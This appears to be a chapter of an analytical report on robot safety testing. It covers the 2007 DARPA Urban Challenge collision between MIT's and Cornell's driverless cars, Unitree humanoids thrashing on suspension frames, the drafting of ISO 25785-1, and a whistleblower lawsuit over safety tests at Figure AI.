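It is hard to be confident that the robots were unchanged. The same study describes them as continuously developed versions of commercial machines, and nobody systematically recorded which software they ran. Memmesheimer and colleagues acknowledge that the missing version numbers make the tests hard to reproduce exactly. The missing numbers also undermine the reason for ending the safety tests, because readers cannot check that the robot in the public park had not changed since it passed in Stuttgart.

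The sweeper removed all ten coffee spills in Phase 2 but spread the coffee over the floor in Phase 3, which suggests that something was different. Larger spills, a different floor or a change to the robot could explain this. The study also names two Adlatus models, the CR700 and the SR1300, in its discussion, but mentions only the SR1300 in its account of the procedure. A log with a serial number and a software version would have shown whether the robot had changed.

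Stopping the tests would have been a mistake even if nobody had changed the robots. The litter robot moved from synthetic lawn on concrete to real grass, among passers-by who had not been briefed. Braking, bumper contact and camera detection can all depend on such conditions. An unchanged robot would also have arrived in Munich with the camera that had missed the grill leg, the sharp turns and the remote mode that hit too hard. Memmesheimer and colleagues report no repairs to any of these, and no rule that would have kept a robot out of Phase 3 after a poor result in Phase 2. They also report no injuries, but two short runs on one day provide little evidence about rare accidents.

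### What changed afterwards

The questionnaires changed more than the robots did. After Phase 2, the park team replaced a general list of usability principles, parts of which non-experts could not follow, with six headings, including whether the robot behaved defensively. For future trials, Memmesheimer and colleagues propose keeping the four categories and three phases but requiring each team to justify its metrics and document every change and exclusion. They would compare numbers directly only between similar cases, and they want others to try the procedure on more robots before relying on it.

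In IFA's view, the trials proved the value of its safety metrics for people who bring mobile robots to market, while Memmesheimer and colleagues, some of whom work at IFA, write that both the deployers and the panel struggled to test safety beyond stairs and obstacle detection. The published results fit Memmesheimer and colleagues' account better. IFA is now contributing what it learned to a technical specification on the use of artificial intelligence in safety functions, which could eventually give similar panels firmer criteria for testing cameras.

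## The 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge and the collision between two driverless cars

The German panel watched one robot at a time, but in 2007 the US agency DARPA let eleven driverless cars onto the same streets at once. Two of them collided in a way that can't be explained by looking at either team's program alone.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007 at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Each car had to drive about 60 miles between checkpoints and obey California's traffic rules, without a human driver or remote control. DARPA designed the course, scored the driving and decided which cars could continue, so the entrants had much less control over their own tests than the German project teams did.

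In *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (2008), Fletcher, Teller and colleagues use both cars' logs to reconstruct the crash between MIT's Talos, a Land Rover, and Cornell's Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe. The cars collided at low speed, sustained minor scrapes, and went on to finish the race.

### From 89 applicants to 11 finalists

By DARPA's count, 89 teams applied, 35 reached the qualifying event, 11 reached the final and six finished. The early rounds relied on technical papers and videos. Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007) reports that the field shrank to 53 teams in May, and that officials then visited those teams and scored their cars.

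These site visits screened teams only roughly. PAVE's *Urban Challenge*, a blog from Princeton University's team, describes a July visit when the team ran into one problem after another that it had never seen in its own tests. The car completed about half of each run, but Princeton still went on to the qualifying event.

That event lasted eight days and used three courses on the air base. On course A, the cars had to merge into and out of two-way traffic. Course B was a 2.8-mile drive past parked cars and obstacles, with a parking task. Course C had four-way stops, where the cars had to work out whose turn it was, and roadblocks that forced them to turn round and find another route. The driverless cars hit only one traffic vehicle during the event. DARPA had planned to take 20 teams into the final but took 11, mainly because there would be people on the course.

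Human drivers provided the traffic at the qualifying event, and DARPA's description of the three courses mentions no meeting between two driverless cars. DARPA's 2005 desert race had not tested such meetings either. In Automation Notebook's *Team Mojavaton Tackles DARPA's Latest Urban Challenge* (2007), the leader of one team recalls that officials used to stop a car whenever another was about to overtake it. The finalists had practice runs together the day before the final, but the final was the first long test of how their cars behaved around one another.

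### Who was on the course and who could stop the cars

Thousands of spectators came to watch. DARPA had laid more than four miles of concrete barriers on the base. *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* (Oren, 2007), an eyewitness report, describes a driverless car passing about three metres away at 25 mph behind one of these barriers.

DARPA sent 30 Ford Tauruses with professional drivers onto the course to make the traffic heavier. It protected these drivers with safety cages, racing seats and fire systems, because it could not test driverless cars in traffic and also keep everyone out of the exclusion zone.

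A chase car followed each driverless car, and the chase car's driver could pause or disable the robot by radio. A paused car stopped but could resume later, much like a category 2 stop. Disabling the car shut off its engine, and the team then had to recover it. DARPA's control centre could also stop every robot on the course at once. Officials around the course noted unsafe driving, and Oren reports that an aircraft circled overhead all day so that they could replay incidents.

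The teams received a map of the roads a day or two before the race. They learned which checkpoints to visit, and in what order, only five minutes before the start, so no team could rehearse its route.

### What Skynet did at the junction

Around four and a half hours into the race, both cars were about to join the Main Circuit, an oval road they had to lap several times during the day. Skynet arrived first, with its chase car behind it and Talos behind the chase car.

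Skynet's software drew the edges of the lane by joining GPS points with straight lines. This worked on straight roads, but on the sharp turn into the circuit it cut off part of the real lane. Concrete barriers protecting a spectator area took up much of what was left. The planner only allowed paths inside the drawn lane, so a small error in the measured position of a barrier could leave the car with no permitted path, and it then braked. Skynet's sensors also produced more false readings within 1.5 m of an obstacle.

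Skynet then detected an obstacle that did not exist. Its tracking software matched laser and radar readings to objects, and a wrong match put a phantom object in the lane. It lasted only about two seconds, but that was enough to trigger a recovery routine for blocked roads, which ran ten times during the race. The car reversed towards the stop line and tried the turn again, this time ignoring small obstacles. When that failed, the routine dropped the lane boundaries as well, but the planner still found no way past the barriers. To keep the car from going back and forth for ever, Cornell's designers had ruled out a second reverse, so Skynet stood still and started a timer.

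Talos was coming around on the left when a slight change in the sensor readings made the path look clear, and Skynet drove forward. Skynet's planner did not account for Talos, because Talos was outside the lane Skynet had drawn and was not yet blocking the path ahead. The lasers on Skynet's sides gave only a rough position for Talos and no speed.

### What Talos did

Talos's software classified every obstacle as either static or moving, with no separate category for vehicles. An object had to exceed 3 m/s to count as moving. The software kept Talos out of the road ahead of a moving obstacle but made no prediction for a static one. Skynet pulled away at about 1.5 m/s, so the software continued to treat it as a cluster of static objects.

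Talos should not have been alongside Skynet. A bug in the code that mapped the drivable area had added 3 m to the left side of the lane, so Talos drove round the chase car instead of queuing behind it. At the stop line it checked for traffic coming from the left, found none and set off. It planned a route round Skynet as if passing a parked car, then turned right to line up with its new lane, and Skynet moved into its path.

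The logs give the last moments to within a fraction of a second:

| Time from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 s before | Skynet starts to track Talos as a moving obstacle |
| 0.55 s before | Talos's planner has no safe path left and calls for an emergency stop |
| About 0.5 s before | Skynet loses track of Talos, which is now too close to its sensors |
| 0.4 s before | DARPA pauses Talos |
| Contact | Talos is moving at 1.5 m/s |
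| 0.75 s after | Talos comes to rest |

After losing track of Talos, Skynet's software assumed that the other car was keeping the same speed and heading, and made no correction. DARPA's pause also came too late. Talos took 1.15 seconds to stop after the pause, so an official would have had to act at least three-quarters of a second sooner, when Talos still seemed to be overtaking successfully.

### Why neither program alone explains the crash

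Talos would have completed its pass if Skynet had stayed where it was, and would have given way if Skynet had pulled off at more than 3 m/s. Fletcher and colleagues identify seven contributing factors, four in Talos and three in Skynet.

The crash would not have happened without an assumption built into each car's software. Talos's software treated anything slow as if it would stay where it was, and Skynet's treated a car outside its lane as irrelevant. Both are reasonable shortcuts among parked cars and attentive human drivers, because parked cars stay put and human drivers keep clear of a car that is behaving oddly. Earlier in the race, DARPA had paused Skynet while it was in the wrong lane, and a chase-car driver mounted the kerb rather than drive in front of it, although there was room to pass on the road. The professional traffic drivers could not make eye contact with a robot, so they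 watched its front wheels to guess where it would go next. Neither Talos nor Skynet could predict the other's movements this way.

A driverless car could therefore build up a long clean record among human drivers who were making allowances for it. Testing the cars against each other would help, but eleven cars form 55 pairs, and each pair can meet in too many ways to test them all.

The tests also shaped the behaviour that failed. When DARPA visited MIT in June 2007, Talos's software still tried to recognise vehicles. During one run, sensor noise made Talos briefly lose track of another car. When Talos detected the car again, it gave the car a new identity number, treated it as a new arrival at the junction and drove off out of turn. MIT responded by removing the vehicle category, which fixed that fault but left the software unable to distinguish a car waiting to move from a concrete block.

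The high speed threshold was another compromise. As Talos moved, its view of stationary objects changed, which could make them appear to move. For example, a patch of wall seen through a gap could look just like an approaching car. With a lower threshold, Talos would have mistaken many stationary objects for moving vehicles.

Both teams had also tuned their cars to change lanes quickly, because cars that lingered in front of oncoming traffic did badly on course A at the qualifying event. The Main Circuit was one-way, so neither car needed to change lanes quickly there, but both were still trying to get into the same lane when they collided.

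### Two teams investigate their own collision

Members of the two teams wrote the paper, so they would not meet even the lowest grade of independence under IEC 61508, which requires someone who did not work on the design. But each team had a reason to check the other's account, since clearing one car could shift blame to the other. They also had both cars' logs, which they needed because Skynet's record of Talos is useless for the last half second and only Talos's log shows what Talos did then.

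A member of the Cornell team told Oren at the time that a bug in a throttle controller had stalled Skynet. The joint paper instead uses the logs to trace the stall to the narrow lane and the phantom obstacle.

Teams check each other less well when they share an interest, and both teams here would rather have faced a hard research problem than made an avoidable mistake. Fletcher and colleagues write that all the factors except Talos's lane-mapping bug "were more than just bugs". They attribute the bug to a gap in test coverage that "holds little to analyze further". Yet by their own account, Talos would have queued behind the chase car if the bug had not been there. An outside investigator would probably have asked why MIT's tests had missed the bug and where else on the course it had widened a lane.

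DARPA sponsored both teams, so it was not an entirely independent judge either. Fletcher and colleagues also invited three other teams to comment on incidents involving those teams' cars, and members of two of the teams helped. One was Intelligent Vehicle Systems, led by engineers from Ford and the parts maker Delphi. But McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, explain that this team had switched to MIT's software architecture before the final, so its members were not really outsiders.

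Earlier that morning, about an hour and a half before its crash with Skynet, Talos collided with Caroline, the German team CarOLO's entry. Caroline was creeping forward, but Talos's software treated it as a static obstacle and tried to drive round it, as it later did with Skynet. Without CarOLO as a second party, Fletcher and colleagues describe this collision mainly from Talos's side. In *Caroline* (2014), the German team writes that its car had pulled right to get past the oncoming Talos. The impact twisted the mounting of Caroline's front laser scanners, and the car's monitoring software then detected communication problems with them.

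This was the more damaging of the two collisions, but the two sides did not investigate it jointly. DARPA's account of the day leaves it out and calls the later crash between MIT and Cornell the "first true accident".

### What the officials could and could not judge

DARPA's officials had to decide within seconds whether to stop a car, and soon afterwards whether it could continue. Unlike the two teams, they could do their job without knowing the cause of the problem. After Talos collided with Caroline, they retired Caroline but let Talos continue. After Talos's later collision with Skynet, they separated the cars and let both continue.

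That decision allowed a car that could not recognise slow-moving vehicles to stay on the course. It would be unfair to blame the officials, who could not see from the roadside how Talos's software had classified Caroline. But a referee who judges only by what the cars do can miss this kind of fault. Somebody would have had to read Talos's log before letting it back into traffic, and nobody was likely to wait for that in a timed race.

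The race also encouraged risk. Oren thought that several teams had raised their cars' maximum speed for the second mission, and that this was getting MIT's car into trouble. He overheard a member of the Carnegie Mellon team, which went on to win, say on the radio that it should accept any penalty for aggressiveness and go faster. If the teams did change their settings, some cars ran in the afternoon with different settings from the ones they had qualified with.

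TerraMax, a 12-ton truck from Oshkosh, gave the officials a much clearer reason to act. According to Oren, it stood motionless for about twenty minutes during a parking task, then suddenly accelerated, jumped a kerb and headed for a disused building. DARPA's control centre paused every vehicle on the course, including those with human drivers. DARPA reports that the truck stopped moments before it would have entered the building. Its team then drove it away manually, and it took no further part. Neither DARPA nor Oren explains the long wait or the sudden start, so their accounts don't show whether both had the same cause. Anyone who had walked up to the truck after fifteen minutes, assuming it had broken down, would have been in great danger.

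Stopping a robot sometimes created a new hazard. When a car called Knight Rider became separated from its chase car, officials paused it in the right-hand lane so that the chase car could catch up. They expected another entrant, Ben, to drive past on the left. But Ben had already checked that the right-hand lane was free and begun to move into it, and the officials paused Ben just in time to prevent a collision with the stationary car.

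### How often the cars failed

McBride and colleagues estimated the failure rate from the number of finishers. If failures occur at random at a steady rate α per mile, the chance of completing x miles without one is e^(−αx). Six of the eleven finalists completed a course of about 60 miles, so

α = −ln(6/11)/60 ≈ 0.010

or about one failure every 100 miles. The 2005 desert race, which five of 23 finalists finished, gives nearly the same rate. US drivers at the time averaged about 1.1 million miles between injuries, and McBride and colleagues conclude that people were about 10,000 times better at avoiding minor accidents. They present this as a rough calculation to start a discussion. It exaggerates the gap, because officials removed at least two of the five retired cars for holding up traffic rather than for hitting anything.

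In another respect, the estimate understates how often the robots failed, because it counts every finisher as a success, though McBride and colleagues acknowledge that some had human help. Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions and near misses between driverless cars, five of them involving Talos. Officials paused at least one car in five of the seven incidents. Even if all eleven cars had driven the full 60 miles, there would have been one incident every 94 miles. Counting these incidents as failures too roughly doubles the failure rate.

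### Repairs the teams proposed

Fletcher and colleagues suggest letting Talos cross a lane boundary to avoid a crash. They also ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded camera images. It found both Skynet and the chase car, but only in a fraction of the frames, and it mistook trees and background clutter for cars. Even a perfect detector would have identified Skynet only as a car, without showing that it was about to pull away.

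They therefore propose that cars send one another their planned movements by radio. They accept that this helps only when the other car has the equipment and sends accurate data. It also might not have prevented this crash. Skynet moved off when a chance change in its sensor readings made its path appear clear, so it could have given almost no advance notice of the move.

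## Humanoid robots that lost control while suspended for testing

The driverless cars in Victorville stood still when officials paused them, but a two-legged robot has to keep working its motors to stay upright. Developers of humanoids, robots built roughly like a person, therefore often hang the machine from a frame while they test it. In 2025, two widely shared videos showed humanoids thrashing on such frames with people close by, and a third showed one kicking an engineer. All three robots were made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. After their cars collided, MIT and Cornell published an analysis of both cars' logs, but the public has little more to go on for these incidents than the videos and what people said about them online.

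### The video of May 2025

The first clip spread on Reddit and X at the start of May 2025. Boing Boing (2025) calls it purported CCTV footage of a training session, and TechSpot points out that it is undated. It seems to come from a factory in China, but according to heise's German news report *Malfunction*, nobody knows which one.

A robot hangs from a small crane with two men beside it. After a few seconds it swings its arms and legs violently and moves forward, knocking over equipment and forcing the men to dodge. It injures nobody. The robot appears to be an H1, Unitree's adult-sized humanoid. *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) gives its height as 1.8 m and weight as 47 kg, and New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* puts its joint torque at up to 360 newton-metres. A joint that strong can push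 with 900 newtons at a point 40 cm away, roughly the weight of a 90 kg person.

The accounts differ on how the robot stopped. Boing Boing reports that one man pulled the crane back and the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air. heise writes that he put the slipped suspension back in position and switched the robot off. Ngo writes that he regained control by adjusting the support, while TechSpot mentions only that he grabbed the harness. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that stopping the robot required a complete power shutdown and that the robot had knocked over the computer controlling it. Software generated that summary, so it deserves the least weight of the five.

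Most of these versions could describe the same few seconds, but the details matter for identifying the cause. If lifting the robot stopped it, the problem probably depended on its feet touching the floor, but if someone switched it off, lifting it may have made no difference.

To switch off an H1, the operator presses the buttons on both batteries at once, then presses them again and holds them for three seconds, according to the *Unitree H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor. The batteries are beneath the robot's left arm. Nobody could safely do this while the arm was flailing, so whoever stopped the robot probably used the remote control or some other switch.

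Explanations of the cause are also uncertain. heise and Ngo report a suspected coding error without identifying it. New Atlas repeats, as a possibility, a theory from the YouTube channel Chris Wabs that a tether on the robot's head upset its sense of balance, so it made dramatic corrections as if it were falling. New Atlas adds that the men may have run a program that went wrong. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presents the tether theory as fact and attributes it to unnamed experts and "investigators", though it may have come from the same guess, repeated between outlets.

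Unitree had not replied to New Atlas when the article appeared, and TechSpot reports that the company had not commented on the video's authenticity or the cause.

### The San Francisco robot that brought down its crane

On 19 July 2025 Cix Liv, who runs a robot-fighting company called REK, posted a video of a humanoid thrashing while suspended from a crane until the crane fell over. "We ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground," Liv explained, according to Futurism. A full-body or whole-body policy is a learned policy that controls the legs, trunk and arms together and keeps the robot balanced while it moves.

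Reports disagree about the robot's model and where the incident happened. Futurism identified the robot as a G1, Unitree's smaller model, while Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, and Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* call it an H1. Fox News reports that the crane nearly collapsed and places the scene in a factory in China. San Francisco is much more likely, because REK works out of a warehouse there, according to Vance (2025) in *Inside San Francisco's Robot Fight Club*, and the startled voices in the clip seem to belong to Liv and his chief technology officer.

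Liv also asked viewers to make the video go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Futurism could not rule out a publicity stunt, though staging the incident would have put his own equipment at risk. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), another machine-written entry, says that technicians narrowly escaped injury. Part of the robot's head apparently flew upwards when it hit the floor, but Liv said that the robot could still walk afterwards.

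### How a balance controller can make a swing worse

A standing robot is like a broomstick balanced on a palm. Any lean grows unless something corrects it. The controller measures the lean with sensors and presses the feet against the floor, which pushes the body back upright.

When a humanoid robot hangs with its feet off the floor, it has no ground to push against, so swinging a leg forward rotates its trunk the other way. The sensors register this as a new tilt, and the controller corrects it by swinging the leg again, which tilts the trunk again. A hanging robot that leans also swings back like a pendulum, instead of toppling further as it would on the floor. A correction designed for the floor can therefore push it at the wrong moment and add to the swing.

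In the simplest model, each correction leaves an error g times as large as the one before, so an initial error e₀ becomes

eₙ = gⁿ·e₀

after n corrections. With g = 0.5, a lean of 2° shrinks to less than 0.1° after five corrections. With g = 1.5, it grows to about 15°. Both values of g are only illustrations, but in this model any value above 1 makes the error grow until the motors reach their limits. Since a controller makes many corrections a second, that can happen before anyone nearby has time to react.

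A learned policy adds another uncertainty because developers usually train it in simulation. If the simulated robot always has the ground within reach of its feet, nobody knows what the policy will do when the real robot hangs from a rope. *Embrace Collisions*, a research paper on humanoid control, begins with a related criticism.

*Embrace Collisions* (2025) criticises humanoid research for concentrating on walking and hand use, although people also sit, lie down and get up from the floor. Its policy, trained with random contacts and very large body rotations, suggests that developers can prepare robots for a wider range of conditions. But hanging from a rope may still fall outside that range.

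Suppliers' instructions already give a safe startup order. MYBOTSHOP has operators hang the H1, power it on and lower it until its feet touch the ground and its body is stable before starting its walking mode. A developer guide from FFTAI, another humanoid maker, also requires the robot to stand firmly on the ground before the learned walking policy takes over. Both procedures depend on the operator following the order. A more robust safeguard would be a program that prevents the policy from starting until the legs carry the robot's weight, and relaxes the joints if they stop carrying it. The program would have to allow brief losses of contact, because a running robot leaves the ground at every stride.

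### How well the explanation fits each H1 case

The explanation for the July incident is probably correct, because it comes from the people who ran the test, reflects badly on them, and describes exactly the step that the suppliers' instructions avoid. But it is one sentence on social media with no log to support it. Futurism (2025) recounts that Liv later told Vance much the same, but this adds little because it comes from the same witness.

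Nobody has established the cause of the May incident, and the video is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, that missing ground contact was the trigger. The robot moved forward, which suggests that its feet were touching the floor at least some of the time. If Boing Boing describes the ending correctly, the robot also went quiet when the man lifted it, which should have made matters worse under that theory.

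This objection doesn't rule out the head-tether theory, because a rope can disturb a robot's balance while its feet are still on the floor. But MYBOTSHOP's instructions are to attach the rope at the shoulders, so either the team didn't follow them or viewers misread a blurry clip.

A conflict between two programs could also have caused erratic movement. MYBOTSHOP warns that the H1's built-in motion program starts when the robot powers on and keeps sending commands even if nobody touches the remote control. If a developer starts another program without first switching to development mode, both programs send commands to the same motors. According to the manual, this can make the robot jitter, which sounds milder than the movement in the video. A log of the motor commands would probably show whether this happened, but nobody has published one.

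### The kick of December 2025

The third incident involved a G1 and had little to do with suspension. In late December 2025, news sites reported that the robot had kicked an engineer during a motion test in China and that he had crouched in pain. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* describes the robot as "controlled by AI to mimic human actions", which makes it sound more autonomous than it probably was.

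Several of the press reports listed in the same entry say the robot was remotely controlled by motion capture, copying a person's movements. VnExpress identifies the injured man as the teleoperator and attributes the injury to a technical delay. It says the robot copied his kick slightly late and hit him because he was within range by then. A Taiwanese report instead attributes the injury to an error in measuring distance. Remote control is the better supported account, but the entry contains no log or statement from Unitree to confirm it.

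If so, the robot copied a kick, as it was supposed to, and neither the software nor the test rules stopped it from kicking with a person in front of its foot. The kick would then not have come from a policy running outside its training conditions. Software must still have kept the robot balanced on one leg, so the operator was not controlling every joint himself.

### Frames that protect the robot but not the people

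heise explains that teams hang humanoids so that the robot does not tip over and get damaged. A rope does that job well, but it leaves the arms and legs free to hit anyone within reach. In May the robot's movements shifted the suspension itself, and in July the crane became a hazard of its own.

A light frame tips over easily. Suppose the frame and the robot together weigh 87 kg, the rope hangs from a point 2 m up, and the frame's feet stand half a metre out from the middle. The frame tips when the sideways pull F, multiplied by the height, exceeds the weight multiplied by that half-metre:

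F = (87 × 9.81 × 0.5) / 2 ≈ 213 newtons

That is less than half the weight of an H1, so a robot that swings hard could plausibly exceed it. Bolting the frame to the floor or hanging the robot from a roof beam would remove this danger. Otherwise the exclusion zone has to allow for a falling frame as well as the robot's limbs.

In all three incidents, people were inside the area that should have been empty. Carelessness may explain some of that, but the start-up procedure also brings people close. After an H1 has stood up on its own motors, someone has to take the rope off. MYBOTSHOP also describes starting the robot from a chair, with an operator bracing it from behind as it rises. Neither method allows an exclusion zone that stays empty whenever the robot can move. A hook that releases from a distance would help with the rope. At the very least, nobody should start an untested program until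 everyone has stepped back.

No outside body has published an investigation of any of the three incidents. The team that ran the May test is unknown, and the only explanation of the July failure came from the people who caused it. Heise judged that the engineers in the May video had apparently not made the test safe enough, which seems right, but its reporter had only the video as evidence.

No source reports a design change after any of the incidents. Liv advised other operators, "Don't do that". A month later, REK's four robots still hung from free-standing frames.

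### Stopping a robot that needs power to stand

A hanging humanoid is the easiest kind to stop, because the rope holds it up when the power goes off. A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, would have suited both H1 tests if the frame had held and someone could have triggered the stop from outside the robot's reach.

Without the rope, the same stop makes the robot fall. Some humanoids now weigh almost 90 kg. In a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished, Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warns that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". If a robot of height L topples like a rigid pole with its feet in place, its head hits the floor at a speed of √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.8 m, that is 7.3 m/s, or about 26 km/h. From a one-degree lean, the fall takes about 1.8 seconds. A real robot's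 knees would probably buckle first and reduce the impact, but a bystander would still have very little time to get clear.

Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said at a 2025 trade fair that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button" (Tech Briefs, 2025). She added that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people even when the robot and the people are not handling the same object.

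Unitree's H1 has what its distributor calls an emergency stop. Pressing two buttons on the remote control puts the robot into damping mode, in which the motors stop driving the joints but still resist movement, so the robot sinks slowly to the ground. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 · Humanoid* advises keeping the workspace clear as it does. For an ordinary shutdown, operators reattach the rope before switching to damping mode, which suggests that they shouldn't rely on the robot landing softly. If the command passes through the robot's ordinary software, it is not an emergency stop in the strict sense.

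Other makers have tried different designs. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid, the 4NE1, first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate's robot has no legs but a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, and the company's co-founder says it "will not fall". The Journal gives no test results for either claim.

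| Way to stop | What has to keep working | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Nothing on the robot | It topples in whatever direction it is leaning |
| Sink on damped joints | The remote link and the motors' resistance | A leaning robot can still tip over |
| Recover, or else collapse inwards | Fault detection and enough of the leg joints | A heavy machine comes down quickly, though close to its own feet |
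| Use a low wheeled base | The wheel brakes | The arms can still hit someone, and a step or a heavy load can tip the base |

Disney researchers have trained a robot to fall with less impact by rewarding landings that did little damage to it, according to Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025). Like the rope, this protects the machine, but it might not protect a person underneath.

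Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that cutting power can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. He wants robots to slow down, change route, pause or stop fully, depending on the situation. His company sells safety controllers, so it would benefit from such a change. He is right about the physics, but a graded response works only if the software judges the situation correctly, and the software may be what has failed. A sensible compromise is a category 1 stop, in which the robot crouches and a separate timer then cuts the power, even if the crouch has failed and the robot will fall.

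### ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must balance

No existing standard covers balancing robots in factories. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of moving about, and the one for personal care robots does not apply in industry. An ISO committee is therefore writing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

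The draft's definition covers two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots with any number of arms, whether or not they look human. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. Dexmate's stable wheeled base would presumably fall outside the definition.

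ISO limits the standard's scope to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The standard leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel only an operator controls, so it would probably not cover the G1 in the December test if the operator steered all its movements. REK's fighting robots are not industrial machines either. The May robot comes closest to fitting the scope, but nobody knows what it was meant to do. For robots within its scope, the standard is to deal with misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. After the July video, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an operator starting a balance policy on a hanging robot.

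More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to Franklin. They met in Boston in July 2025, in Barcelona that October, and in Seoul early in 2026. Werner, in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*, puts attendance in Barcelona at 40 to 50. The leaders of the US delegation in 2025 came from Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and A3, so robot makers have a lot of influence over the rules for their own products, though they also know more than anyone else about how these robots fail.

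The main argument is over how strict the standard should be. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), published by Novanta, a member of the working group, describes avoiding overly prescriptive requirements as a central challenge. The group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them. That leaves room for better ways to crouch or collapse, whereas a rule requiring an immediate power cut would do harm. But a looser standard leaves more to the judgment of whoever decides whether a robot meets it, and two test laboratories could judge the same fall differently unless they share a method. According to The Robot Report, an IEEE group has called for measurable stability criteria and standard test methods, which would reduce such disagreements.

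ISO approved the project in May 2025 and plans to publish around May 2028, which Franklin calls quick for a standard. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee-draft stage and was under consultation. It must still go through a wider round of comments and voting before final approval. A second part, on fitting these robots into particular workplaces, will follow.

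## Who checks a humanoid maker's safety tests: Figure AI and Agility Robotics

Until ISO 25785-1 is ready, makers of humanoids largely decide for themselves which safety tests to run and whether to publish the results. One set of tests at Figure AI, a Californian company, became public only because the engineer who ran them lost his job and sued. Agility Robotics, based in Oregon, has publicly described its safety design and says one of its robots has passed an independent assessment.

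Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He accuses Figure of firing him in retaliation for his safety warnings. Figure denies this.

### What Gruendel says the robot did

In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the Figure 02 could hit. Figure had already used this model on an assembly line at a BMW plant. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes his claims that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He calculated that this force was more than twice that needed to fracture an adult's skull.

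He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee standing next to it when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post on the complaint, adds that a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. None of the press accounts explains what program the robot was running when it hit the refrigerator, or whether anyone found the cause.

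If these incidents happened as Gruendel describes, people were standing inside what should have been an exclusion zone. He also alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents or tracking near misses, according to the law firm DDG's summary of the case. Without such a system, nobody could tell whether the punch was the first of its kind. Gruendel set up an anonymous survey for staff to report problems, and says that some brought their concerns directly to him instead.

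### What he says management did with his warnings

Gruendel formally started work in October 2024. He alleges that in his first week he found no safety procedures or risk assessments, and that the only other person responsible for workers' safety was a contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his first safety plan, but he says they also told him they disliked written product requirements. That would have been a problem for an outside reviewer too, who needs a stated limit to test the robot against.

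Early in 2025 Adcock asked Gruendel what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel says that he wrote a plan, that Adcock skipped the meeting he held about it, and that Adcock then ignored a shorter version. Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, reports Gruendel's claim that his weekly safety meetings with Adcock became fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly.

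Gruendel says that after the impact tests he warned Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and got no answer. He then told Edelberg that the company must immediately move staff away from the robots. He also pressed for an emergency stop to protect people working near them, and alleges that the company cooperated at first but then largely gave up on it. He says he discovered in August that Figure had removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

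Gruendel's most serious claim for people outside the company is that Figure gutted a safety plan he had presented to two prospective investors, after the plan had contributed to their decision to invest. He told executives that this could be interpreted as fraudulent. Kalil writes that the cuts came after the funding round closed, while Landymore places them before the July impact tests. Either way, the company could change the plan without telling the investors.

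### Figure's denial and the state of the case

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court. Gruendel says that the company cited a change in business direction at the time, and that he received a $10,000 raise and a favourable review about five weeks before the dismissal.

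If the complaint describes the review accurately, the raise makes poor performance harder to believe, but it does not prove retaliation. Gruendel's public statements were more favourable than his complaint. Kalil points out that Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn in June 2025, but that post was about the battery, and employees seldom criticise their employer on LinkedIn.

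Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*. Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote about the case in November 2025. The suit was still pending in March 2026, according to *Meet Figure AI*, AllMind AI's machine-written summary of a CNBC profile.

A verdict may not settle whether the robot was safe, because the jury would have to decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel. It could side with the company even if every force reading was correct, or with Gruendel because he honestly reported a danger he had overestimated. The case could still make the test records public, which would help outside engineers more than the verdict would.

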